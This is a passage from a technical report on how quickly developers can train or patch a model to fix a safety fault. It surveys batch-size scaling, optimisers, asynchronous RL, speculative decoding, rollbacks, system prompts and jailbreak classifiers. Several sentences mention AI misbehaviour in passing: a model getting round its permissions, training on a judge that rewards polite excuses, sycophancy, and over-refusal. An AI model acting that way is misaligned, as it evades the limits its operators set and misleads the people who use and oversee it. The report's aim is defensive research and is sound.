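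Someone with an urgent fix would probably have more chips available, but none of these runs tested that. With 128 prompts per batch, each update took about six minutes on average. If extra chips could keep that time constant for larger batches, 15 updates with 1,024 prompts each would take 90 minutes, and six updates with 4,096 prompts each would take 36 minutes. The 4,096-prompt option would use 60% more responses in total than the 1,024-prompt option and need about 32 times as many chips as the 128-prompt batches. That would be wasteful in ordinary training but might be acceptable in an emergency.

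Larger batches can therefore keep saving time even after the model starts learning less from each response. The Tencent team defines the critical batch size as the smallest batch that needs at most twice as many updates as the best batch tested. In this table, that is 2,048 prompts, or about 16,000 responses, but it would be higher if batches above 4,096 prompts reduced the number of updates further.

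The table also shows that the 500 updates in the worked example are only an assumption. A 30-billion-weight model improved somewhat at competition mathematics after as few as six updates, but a fix that changes the model's behavior across many kinds of task could take far more.

### What happens with several updates per round

Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, found a less favourable result for large batches. They trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on rounds of 512 to 8,192 responses. Like the Tencent team, they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, but they split each round into eight parts and updated the model on each.

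In these runs, larger batches made worse use of each response, and the difference grew with the learning rate. At the lowest rate, rounds of 4,096 responses needed 1.4 times as many responses to reach 15% accuracy as rounds of 512. At a rate ten times higher, they needed 2.3 times as many. Li and colleagues fitted the number of responses with the same form of equation that McCandlish and colleagues used for data:

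N = N_min (1 + B/B*)

where B is the number of responses per round. The critical batch size B*, which again needs twice the minimum data, fell from about 9,300 responses at the lowest learning rate to 4,000 and then 1,900 as the rate rose.

Li and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the loss. If the batch becomes four times as large, the square-root rule doubles the learning rate. Averaging over more responses also halves the noise, and because Adam rescales each gradient by its typical size, the useful part of the gradient makes up about twice as large a share of the step. The useful part of each step is therefore four times as long, and the same number of responses gives a quarter as many steps. The model moves just as far in the useful direction, but one long step on a curved surface loses more progress to overshooting than four short ones. The lost progress grows with the square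 of the step length, so the long step loses four times as much as the four short steps combined.

McCandlish and colleagues assumed that each batch size used its best learning rate, whereas Li and colleagues set the learning rate with the square-root rule. Tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size might therefore remove some of the penalty for large batches.

### Collapse after a fixed number of responses

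The second clock in the paper's title measures how long training lasts before it fails. Li and colleagues counted a run as failed when accuracy dropped below half its best value so far, or when the gradient stayed abnormally large. Most of their runs used clipping, a safeguard that ignores a token once its probability has fallen more than 20% or risen more than 28% from its value when the model generated the rollout. To study failure, they switched clipping off.

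Without clipping, a run with 512 responses per round failed after 648 updates, while two runs with 4,096 responses failed after 56 and 80. Measured in responses, all three failed at a similar point, between 29,000 and 41,000. This fits the idea that a run collapses once the weights have drifted a certain distance, because the square-root rule keeps the drift per response constant. The predicted failure point is

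N_fail = C√b/η

where b is the number of responses per update, η the learning rate and C a constant for the model and task. Of the 18 unclipped runs that failed, 14 did so within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction.

Individual runs were less predictable. Li and colleagues judged failure by the size of the gradient, and by that measure two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions failed after 23,000 and 101,000 responses. Clipping made the small-batch runs last about twice as long and a large-batch run about four times as long. A developer therefore can't simply raise the learning rate to finish a safety fix sooner. If the fix needs more responses than the model can train on before it collapses, the developer has to use a lower rate or more protection, such as clipping.

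Li and colleagues propose starting with small batches, so the model learns more from each response, then switching to larger batches for stability before the predicted failure point. They generated the first 24,600 responses in rounds of 512 and the rest in rounds of 4,096 or 8,192. These runs did almost as well as the best run with a constant batch size. Results were similar when the switch came anywhere between 25,000 and 74,000 responses, but switching at 12,000 lost part of the advantage.

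If the longest rollout determines how long each round takes, this schedule is hardly faster than a well-chosen constant batch size. To generate about 98,000 responses, the run that switches to 4,096 needs 66 rounds (48 small and 18 large), and the run that switches to 8,192 needs 57. A constant batch of 1,536, which had the best final accuracy of all the constant batch sizes, needs 64. The schedule would save more time in a longer run, where the small rounds make up a smaller share of the total.

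### Why the two studies disagree

The Tencent team found no clear penalty for batches of up to 8,192 responses, while Li and colleagues found one at 4,096. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of updates per round. When training is synchronous and each round has one update, the model trains on responses generated by its current weights. If a round has eight updates, the weights have already changed by the second. They change more per update with a large batch, and clipping then removes more of the gradient. The clipped tokens made up only about 0.5% of a large batch, but their gradient was more than half as long as the full gradient.

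Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also ran their model with a single update per round, where clipping has no effect, and the larger batch still needed 20% to 45% more responses. The Tencent team could easily have missed a difference of that size, because it compared learning at checkpoints 40,000 responses apart and the model took about 120,000 responses to reach the target. The team's table also shows 20% more responses at 128 prompts than at 64, which may be a real difference or only a result of when the team tested the model.

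The studies also used different models. Li and colleagues did most of their work on a model with 1.5 billion weights and responses of up to 3,072 tokens. When they repeated the comparison on a 7-billion-weight model, the larger batch needed twice as many responses, but they ran each batch size only once. The two studies don't show which result applies to a frontier model. Both found that a batch can grow to thousands of responses before the cost per response doubles, unless the learning rate is very high.

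Making several updates per round can still reduce total time, even if it uses responses less efficiently. When rollouts take hours, making eight updates from one round saves far more time than generating 40% more responses adds, because a cluster can generate the extra responses in parallel.

### Early speed and the final result

Both studies ask how quickly a model reaches a modest target. Khatri and colleagues looked at what happens in much longer runs, using more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and described its progress with the curve

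R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^β)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the share it solves at the start, and A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and β determines how steeply the curve rises. If β is 2, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes three times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes about ten times.

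Larger batches learned more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher performance. With smaller batches, results on other mathematics tests stopped improving early, even while the model kept getting better at problems like those in training. A developer who compares batch sizes in short trial runs could therefore pick one that produces a small improvement sooner but can't reach the level the fix requires, however long training continues.

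The ceiling also depended on details of the training program. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generate text and those that train the model calculate token probabilities slightly differently, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to these differences. Finding such a problem during an emergency could take longer than the training run.

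A developer could use these curves to save time by starting several versions of a fix at once and stopping those whose predicted ceiling is too low. Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of a run from the first, usually leaving out about the first 1,500 chip-hours, which is about 19 hours on the 80 chips they used for a single run. Their estimates of the ceiling varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs.

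The longest run on the 8-billion-weight model used 100,000 chip-hours for 7,400 updates. On 80 chips, this would take about 52 days, or ten minutes per update. The run used asynchronous training, in which the model continues to generate rollouts during updates. In the smaller experiments, 64 chips generated rollouts while 16 trained the model. A larger mixture-of-experts model matched the small model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation, so frontier models may need less training for the same kind of improvement than these figures suggest.

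### How much a rollout can teach

Reinforcement learning needs so many rollouts partly because each one provides so little information. A reward that only distinguishes success from failure carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, however long the rollout. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every token of an example answer shows the model what it should have written. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) notes that computer tasks can now take dozens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens but still produce only a single number as the reward.

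The Tencent model reached its target after about 123,000 responses. If each provided one bit, the rewards contained at most 123,000 bits, or about 15 kilobytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses a similar argument to explain why LoRA adapters work so well in reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even with a rank of 1. Such an adapter adds only 8,192 weights to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. A model with 250 such matrices would still get about two million new weights, far more than it needs to store 123,000 bits.

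LoRA's success fits this argument but doesn't prove it. A small adapter might also be enough because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, which may require only a simple change to the weights. Either way, LoRA does little to shorten a run, because the model still has to generate every rollout. LoRA makes the new weights quicker to send, but sending them took only 2% to 6% of the time at Moonshot AI.

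A small amount of information per rollout means a noisy gradient, and therefore a larger useful batch. Wei and colleagues measured how this depends on the length of the task by training small networks to control simulated robots. For a running robot, the gradient noise scale rose from 144 rollouts when each task had 5 actions to 4,032 when it had 200. They estimate how closely a batch's gradient matches the direction of the true gradient as

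c / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν is the noise scale, B the number of rollouts and c the best match possible with an unlimited batch. In the short task, a batch of 512 gets to 88% of that best match. In the long task it gets to only 34%, and a batch of 4,096 to 71%.

Longer tasks therefore make each round slower, but they also make larger batches more useful, which could let a developer with extra chips train in fewer rounds. This probably wouldn't make up for the slower rounds, since going from a 20-minute rollout to a four-hour one would require one-twelfth as many rounds to keep training time the same.

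Wei and colleagues also tested language models, including one with 4 billion weights that learned to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. PPO did better than GRPO with 128 or 512 rollouts per update because its critic reduced the noise, but the two were about equal with 2,048. In one comparison, PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computation. A critic could therefore save a lot of computation for a developer short of chips, but it helps little if the developer can generate thousands of rollouts at once. These were single training runs of 200 updates each, so small differences may be due to chance.

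### What changes with safety rewards

Nearly all the language-model results above come from mathematics problems, with some from programming and computer tasks. A program can check the answers to such problems almost perfectly, and the experiments used problems that the model solved only some of the time. Safety training often has neither advantage.

Training is slower when the dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a model tries to get round its permissions in one of every 1,000 rollouts. With eight rollouts per prompt, only 0.8% of the groups contain both good and bad behaviour. A batch of 1,024 prompts, or 8,192 rollouts, then has only about eight groups that teach the model anything about this fault. The developer needs much larger batches, or prompts that provoke the fault more often. If the model misbehaves half the time, more than 99% of the groups are useful. The Tencent team used the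 same principle when it favoured problems that the model solved about half the time.

The score may also be unreliable. Deciding whether a model deceived a user or took an unreasonable risk usually requires judgement, which a developer may leave to another model. Larger batches help average out the noise from this judge's random mistakes, but not its consistent mistakes. If the judge always gives high scores to polite excuses, for example, a larger batch will only train the model more efficiently to make them.

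Some safety fixes could need smaller batches than mathematics training does. If a model often complies with the same kind of request when it should refuse, and a refusal is easy to recognise, most groups of answers to the same prompt contain both good and bad ones. The gradients from these groups also point in a similar direction, so a modest batch gives an accurate overall gradient, and adding chips soon stops speeding up the run. Such a run might need few updates, and short answers would make each round quick.

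The same run can become much harder as the model improves. Once the fault appears in 1% of rollouts instead of half, only about 8% of groups of eight are useful, so the developer needs roughly 13 times as many rollouts to get the same number of useful groups. A large cluster can generate them in parallel, but each round still lasts as long as its slowest rollout.

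## Which algorithms and systems shorten a training run, and at what cost?

A method can shorten a training run by reducing either the number of steps or the time per step. Learning-rate rules, growing batches and newer optimisers let a run take fewer steps. Other methods reduce the time chips spend waiting for each other or for the slowest rollout. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on ordinary text, mathematics and programming, so their value for a safety fix is largely inferred.

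### Matching the learning rate to the batch

A larger batch saves steps only if each step also makes more progress. For plain gradient descent, the usual rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *Seesaw*, derive this rule by comparing one step on 2B examples at a learning rate of η with two steps on B examples each at η/2. If the gradient barely changes between the two small steps, both methods move the weights by η times the average gradient. The large step adds noise with a variance of η²σ²/(2B), where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient, and the two small steps add (η/2)²σ²/B each, which sums to the same amount. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate therefore gives the same result in half the steps.

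Adam needs a smaller increase in learning rate because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. As long as the gradient consists mostly of noise, that size falls with the square root of the batch size. Doubling the batch therefore makes the useful part of each step about 1.4 times as long, even at the same learning rate. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 1.4 as well doubles the useful part, which is why the rule for Adam uses the square root.

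Both derivations fail for very large batches, because the gradient changes during a long step and noise no longer dominates. The square-root rule can also fail at ordinary batch sizes. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. Under the rule, the best learning rate should have risen 32-fold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, but it rose only about threefold. A developer who followed the rule would have set the rate about ten times too high.

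### Growing the batch during pretraining

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining to reduce the effect of noise. A larger batch also reduces the effect of noise, and it reduces the number of training steps as well. Therefore, when the ordinary schedule would halve the learning rate, the Seesaw method divides it by only 1.4 and doubles the batch size.

Many training runs lower the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve. With Seesaw, such a run needs at least 2/π, or 64%, of the usual steps, so it can take up to 36% less time if the developer adds chips as the batch grows. Meterez and colleagues tested the method on models with 150 to 600 million weights, starting each run at roughly the critical batch size. The number of steps fell by about 36%, as predicted, and the final losses were almost the same (2.7132 with Seesaw and 2.7128 without, for the largest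 model).

By the time the ordinary schedule would have cut the learning rate to a tenth, the batch is ten times its original size, and the developer needs ten times as many chips to keep the step time constant. Most of the saving comes near the end, so in theory a rerun from a late checkpoint could cover the last tenth of the tokens in only about 8% of the usual steps. But the batch would have to start the rerun at more than six times its original size and keep growing, so it would probably exceed the largest useful size well before the end.

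Results got worse when the batch grew faster than it does in Seesaw, or when it started well above the critical batch size. Meterez and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of Adam whose steps don't shrink as the gradient does. Near the lowest point of the loss, the weights jump back and forth across it. A larger batch removes noise but doesn't stop these jumps, so the learning rate has to fall.

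For the same reason, they predict that the batch warm-up of Merrill and colleagues, which raises the learning rate each time the batch doubles, will eventually become unstable. Merrill's run worked well, but it doubled the batch only twice, which is too few times to settle whether the method becomes unstable. Both teams measured how well their models predicted text or did on standard tests, and neither checked safety behaviour.

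### How Muon changes an update

Muon, the optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, saves steps by changing how gradients become updates. Suppose the gradient for a matrix with four weights has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). The singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into patterns, gives two here, with strengths of 10 and 0.1. In the strong pattern, all four weights change together, while in the weak one, the two weights on the diagonal change in one direction and the other two in the opposite direction.

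Plain gradient descent would move the weights a hundred times as far along the strong pattern as along the weak one. Adam would rescale all four numbers to about 1, which loses the weak pattern. Muon sets both strengths to 1, which gives an update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and moves the weights equally far along both patterns.

A full Muon update has four steps:

1. Add the new gradient G to a decaying sum of earlier ones: M ← G + βM.
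2. Form G + βM, which gives the newest gradient extra weight.
3. Set all the strengths in this matrix to about 1. Call the result O.
4. Update the weights: W ← W − η(0.2√n · O + λW).

In the last step, n is the longer side of the matrix, and the factor 0.2√n makes the update about as large as a typical Adam update. The term λW is ordinary weight decay.

Calculating the exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon instead uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication. In the version tested in *Muon* (2025), each round turns a strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 1 and 0.1 become 0.70 and 0.71. The strengths need to be similar, but they don't have to equal 1.

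### Does Muon allow larger batches?

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW. The company trained models with 500 million weights at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on up to 128 chips. Muon reached the same loss sooner than AdamW on the same number of chips. At each of three larger sizes (1, 2 and 4 billion weights), AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2.

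Someone with many chips mainly needs to know how an optimizer performs beyond the critical batch size. Essential AI divided the number of tokens AdamW needed by the number Muon needed. In the 1-billion-weight model, this ratio stayed level or rose as the batch grew, so Muon kept its advantage even with very large batches. Muon also needs more tokens once the batch is large enough, but it starts from a lower number.

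*Muon* (2025) found much the same in a smaller replication. Muon reached each loss with 48% to 52% of AdamW's computation, and its advantage in tokens grew with the batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) extended the comparison to much larger models. One had 72 billion weights, about 8 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. With twice AdamW's batch size, Muon ended with a lower loss, without the sudden jumps seen with AdamW. The larger-batch runs also started with a smaller batch and increased it early, which may account for part of the gain.

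If this holds for a frontier model, doubling the batch size would halve the number of steps. Training on 15 trillion tokens, estimated at 58 days with batches of 17 million tokens, would then take 29 days with twice as many chips. These comparisons measured loss and general ability, so a developer would still have to check whether a model trained with Muon behaves as safely as its predecessor. There is no comparable evidence that Muon saves steps in fine-tuning.

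### Averaging less often

In ordinary data parallelism, chips exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo instead gives each group of chips its own copy of the model. The groups train separately for many steps, then combine the changes to their copies and continue from the result.

This helps most when the groups are far apart. Suppose a step takes five seconds of calculation and exchanging results between two distant data centres takes 30 seconds. Then 100 steps take 58 minutes if the data centres exchange results after every step, but about nine minutes if they do so only once, at the end. A developer could therefore use chips in several places for one urgent run, even if the connections between them are slow.

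DiLoCo changes how batch size affects training, though it doesn't reduce the number of steps by itself. If eight groups each use batches of 2 million tokens, the system processes 16 million tokens per step, but the updates to each group's copy of the model have the noise of a 2-million-token batch. Combining the copies later cancels some of that noise, which may allow a larger total batch than ordinary data parallelism does. If the groups train separately for too long, their copies drift apart and the average becomes less useful. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fits scaling laws to DiLoCo for general language-model training, not for safety fixes.

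### Training while the model is still writing

In reinforcement learning, most of the waiting comes from long rollouts. Asynchronous systems reduce this waiting by having some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights whenever enough rollouts have finished.

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe a system that uses three quarters of its chips for generation. When new weights arrive, these chips interrupt their unfinished rollouts, load the weights and continue writing. A single rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. Compared with a synchronous version of the same system, training times were:

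| Weights | Task | Chips | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | mathematics | 128 | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | mathematics | 192 | 57.7 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.3 |
| 14 billion | programming | 256 | 48.8 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.2 |
| 32 billion | programming | 384 | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.6 |

The final test scores differed by at most 1.4 points. Speedups over verl, a widely used synchronous system, were smaller, between 1.5 and 2.3 times. The largest model gained least in both comparisons, so frontier models may not see the same speedups, although each result comes from a single run.

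*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) also updates the weights while rollouts are in progress. On 128 H100 chips, it trained a model with 7 billion weights to the same rewards about twice as fast as the best stable conventional setup, which made 32 updates per round. Conventional training diverged at 64 updates per round.

When the weights are updated in the middle of a rollout, the later tokens come from recent weights even if the first ones came from old weights. Piché and colleagues found that these mixed rollouts were much closer to what the newest model would have written than rollouts generated entirely by old weights. Khatri and colleagues found that long runs using this method also levelled off at higher performance than runs using ordinary PPO on old rollouts.

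Partial rollouts are a simpler alternative. The system limits how many tokens a rollout can add in each round and continues unfinished ones in the next. Discarding late rollouts is riskier because it can favour short answers, as *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. If a model tends to misbehave late in a long task, the system would discard many of the rollouts that matter most for the fix.

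Asynchronous training also takes more memory, because the chips that generate rollouts need a stable copy of the weights while the training chips update another copy. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), total memory use usually less than doubles, since the generating chips don't need the optimiser's stored data and can use lower-precision weights.

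### From a week to a day

These measured speedups compare systems with the same number of chips. With unlimited chips, the saving depends on how old a rollout may be. Piché and colleagues give the maximum staleness as

maximum staleness = time for the longest rollout / time per update

rounded up to a whole number. In the earlier example, the longest rollout took 1,280 seconds and the fix needed 500 updates, so synchronous training took at least 7.4 days. If rollouts may be up to eight updates old, a new update can follow every 1,280/8 = 160 seconds. The 500 updates then take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, plus up to 21 minutes to generate the first rollouts. With four-hour computer tasks, the minimum falls from 83 days to about ten and a half.

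Synchronous training with eight updates per round has almost the same minimum. But asynchronous training uses fresher data, because most rollouts finish long before the longest one and are only an update or two old when the system uses them. It also keeps the chips busy throughout.

Reaching the 22-hour minimum takes a large cluster. The training chips must complete each update within 160 seconds, and the generating chips must supply a new batch in the same time, eight times as often as in the synchronous run. Once the cluster is large enough, adding chips doesn't shorten the run further. Piché and colleagues point out that the limit is then how fast a model can write a single rollout and how long its environment takes to respond.

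### Correcting for old rollouts

An old rollout comes from an earlier version of the model, so training on it as if the current model had written it pushes the weights in a slightly wrong direction. The usual correction is importance weighting. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much, because the current model would write it 1.5 times as often.

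Ordinary PPO uses the same ratio for clipping. If the token came from a successful rollout, PPO stops raising its probability, because the ratio of 1.5 is above the usual upper limit of 1.2. Clipping keeps updates small when rollouts are new, but with old rollouts it holds the model close to an outdated version of itself.

AReaL separates the two uses of the ratio. For each token, it maximises

(π_prox/π_old) × min(uA, clip(u, 0.8, 1.2)A), where u = π/π_prox

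Here π_old is the token's probability when the model wrote it, π_prox is its probability just before the current training step, π is its probability as the weights change during that step, and A is the advantage. Limits of 0.8 and 1.2 are common. If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.31, u is 1.03, which is within the limits, so the token still contributes to the update, with a weight of 1.5.

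Fu and colleagues tested the correction on the 1.5-billion-weight model. The table shows its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems after 250 steps:

| Maximum staleness | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | not needed |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| no limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

A staleness of up to eight lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with the correction, and sharply without it. The very low result at four is probably an unlucky run, because the model trained at four also did worse than the model trained at eight on three other mathematics tests. Fu and colleagues count staleness in training steps and make several smaller updates within each step, so a staleness of eight corresponds to more than eight weight updates. Khatri and colleagues found no difference between staleness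 limits of four and eight when training with the PipelineRL method.

### How training fails when rollouts are too old

The limit on staleness also depends on the learning rate, because a higher rate changes the model more with each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied staleness and the learning rate in models with 1 and 3 billion weights. They used GRPO without any special correction and sent new weights to the generating chips once every S updates. The highest learning rate that kept training stable was roughly proportional to 1/S.

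This can cancel the benefit of asynchronous training. Suppose a run is already at its highest stable learning rate, and the developer makes the rollouts eight times as stale. The learning rate then has to fall to an eighth of its original value. If progress per update is proportional to the learning rate, the run needs eight times as many updates and saves no time. A developer benefits only if the original rate was well below the limit, or if a correction such as AReaL's raises the limit.

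Lowering the learning rate a little may only postpone collapse. In the runs that collapsed, the number of updates beforehand was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate about doubled the number of updates. Song and colleagues therefore warn that a long period of rising rewards doesn't prove that a run is stable. A developer who tests new settings in a short trial could see good results and then have the full run collapse.

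*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines the problems that arise at an extreme staleness of 1,024. Ordinary clipping discards too many of the old tokens for the model to learn well. Much looser clipping restores fast early learning but allows harmful updates. These come from tokens with a negative advantage that the current model is now unlikely to write. Old rollouts still contain these tokens, so training keeps lowering their probabilities, which can destabilise the model.

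Even moderate staleness can reduce accuracy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per set of rollouts from 4 to 16 in an 8-billion-weight model, and accuracy fell with every algorithm tested.

The AReaL and PipelineRL experiments covered only mathematics and programming, and some safety fixes might tolerate less staleness. If training turns a model from answering most dangerous requests to refusing most of them within 20 updates, a rollout from eight updates ago comes from a model that behaved very differently. A fix that changes behaviour gradually would have less of this problem.

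### Writing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding makes a long rollout finish sooner, whereas asynchronous training only keeps chips busy while it runs. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass, accepting or rejecting them by a rule that leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged. If the main model accepts most of the proposals, it generates several tokens in little more than the time it normally needs for one.

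Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, give an upper limit for the speedup of a whole training step:

speedup ≤ 1 / (R/α + 1 − R)

R is the share of the step spent generating text, and α is the average number of tokens written per pass. In one experiment with an 8-billion-weight model, generation took 100 of the step's 151 seconds and α was 3.32, so the whole step could become at most 1.86 times faster. Generation became 1.8 times faster and the whole step 1.4 times faster. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose in the same way with and without the method.

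The speedup depends on how well the draft model suits the task. When Iso and colleagues trained it on ordinary conversations instead of answers to the mathematics problems, the generation speedup fell from 1.77 times to 1.51 times. Proposing more tokens at a time also reduced the speedup. For a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, drafts of three tokens made generation 1.53 times faster, but drafts of seven made it slower than normal. Copying likely continuations from earlier text, instead of using a draft model, was also slower than normal.

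Other papers report similar gains. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) kept training its draft model during reinforcement learning. On top of partial rollouts, this made generation about twice as fast and the full training process 1.7 times as fast. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports training 1.4 to 2.3 times as efficient as with earlier systems. According to *BubbleSpec* (2026), the gains shrink when each chip generates many rollouts at once, because drafting then takes more time. They also shrink when the main model changes too quickly for the draft model to keep up, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

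Speculative decoding and asynchronous training can be combined, though the combined speedup is less than the product of their separate speedups. Iso and colleagues found that speculation made an asynchronous step only 1.24 times faster, because much of the generation already overlapped with training. For a model with 235 billion weights, they simulated a combined speedup of up to 2.5 times. A developer with unlimited chips could gain more from speculation, because the longest rollout would then limit training speed. If that rollout became 1.8 times faster, the 22-hour minimum would fall to about 12 hours.

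Speculative decoding is probably the safest of these methods for an urgent fix, even though Iso and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. The model trains on the same kind of rollouts as before, so the method should not affect what it learns. The developer can also train the draft model in advance, using the current model's answers to the safety prompts.

### A score for every token

A developer can also get more out of each rollout. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token that the student, the model in training, has written, instead of giving the whole rollout a single score. For a token y, the score can be

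log π_teacher(y) − log π_student(y)

The student might begin its reply to a dangerous request with a word of agreement, to which it assigns a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns 0.05. The score is then about −2.5, so training makes the word less likely. A rollout of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 such scores, which show where the student went wrong, not only whether it did. The teacher can calculate them all in parallel because the text already exists.

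The model may therefore need far fewer rollouts than with a single reward. The rollouts can also be shorter, since the teacher can score the beginning of an answer before the student has finished it. At 50 tokens per second, the first 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds, while a full rollout of 64,000 tokens takes about 21 minutes. Shorter rollouts won't help if the fault appears only near the end of a long task.

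The method requires a teacher that already behaves well. If a recent update caused the fault, the previous version could serve as the teacher. The developer could also use the same model with detailed safety instructions in its prompt, and train the student to behave that way without them. But if every available model has the fault, the student will learn it from the teacher, so the developer first has to produce a better model another way. The student would also learn to refuse too often from a teacher that does.

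### When small batches are better

Most of these methods let a developer use more chips. Marek and colleagues argue that small batches have advantages when chips are limited. In their experiments, small batches, even those of a single sequence, performed as well as or better than larger ones for the same amount of computation, and worked across a much wider range of learning rates and other settings. The researchers suggest that a large step requires the optimiser to predict the loss far from the current weights, which makes good settings more important.

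With small batches, the optimisers Muon, Adam and plain gradient descent all reached similar losses in the 30-million-weight model, and the gaps between them grew with the batch size. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain gradient descent with a batch size of one matched AdamW with a batch size of 512, although AdamW used published settings not tuned for this comparison.

Some earlier studies had found that very small batches do badly. Marek and colleagues trace this to β₂, the setting that determines how quickly Adam forgets the size of past gradients. Researchers usually keep it constant, so with a smaller batch Adam averages over fewer tokens. Marek and colleagues instead change it to

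β₂′ = β₂^(B′/B)

where B is the old batch size and B′ the new one. Going from a batch of 16 to a batch of 1 changes β₂ from 0.95 to 0.997. With this adjustment, small batches did as well as large ones in a repeat of one of the earlier experiments.

They advise using the smallest batch that keeps every chip busy, which takes at least several hundred tokens per chip. At 500 tokens per chip, 10,000 chips already need a batch of 5 million tokens, so the advice hardly restricts a developer who reruns pretraining on a large cluster.

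Small batches matter more when a developer tests many possible fixes at once, with only a few chips for each. They make a promising fix less likely to fail because of a badly chosen learning rate, and they can save a round of trial runs. They also added little training time on a fixed machine in the Baseten timings. Marek and colleagues tested pretraining and fine-tuning on mathematics, but not on safety data. Safety examples may be less consistent, which would make a batch of one noisier.

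## What can be fixed without a new training run?

A developer can often reduce the harm from a fault without retraining the model. It can restore an older version, change the instructions or filters around the model, or directly alter the model's internal calculations or weights. Many of these changes take minutes or hours to make, so testing them may well take longer.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

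If a recent update introduced a fault, the quickest fix is usually to return to the previous version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made its model sycophantic. This requires a saved checkpoint and the software that ran it, but no new data. The old version has already passed its launch tests and served real users, so the developer can skip most of the evaluation. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, loads in 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, though a company would probably switch its servers over in groups to keep the service running.

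A rollback removes everything the update changed, including improvements and any other safety fixes. It doesn't fix faults older than the checkpoint it restores. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but the increase didn't look alarming at the time. By GPT-5.4 the habit was obvious, and going back one version would not have removed it.

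### Changing the system prompt

The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. An instruction added there affects the whole answer. A developer can write one in minutes, without training data, and it applies from the next conversation.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause of the goblin habit. When employees noticed the habit while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction against it. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A list like this covers only the cases the developer has thought of, and the habit remains in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention the creatures.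 The company gave no figures for how well the instruction worked.

Removing a prompt can help too. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which came from a system prompt, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. These mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026.

An instruction is probably too weak to rely on alone to prevent a dangerous behaviour. During a long task it is a small part of the text the model works from, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

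### Updating a separate classifier

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Updating it usually involves some training, but the main model stays the same, so its other abilities don't need retesting.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a classifier can adapt to new jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. When the developer finds a successful jailbreak, a language model writes up to 1,000 variations on it. The developer then fine-tunes the classifier on these variations and on harmless requests, and adjusts its threshold to keep the number of wrongly blocked requests about the same.

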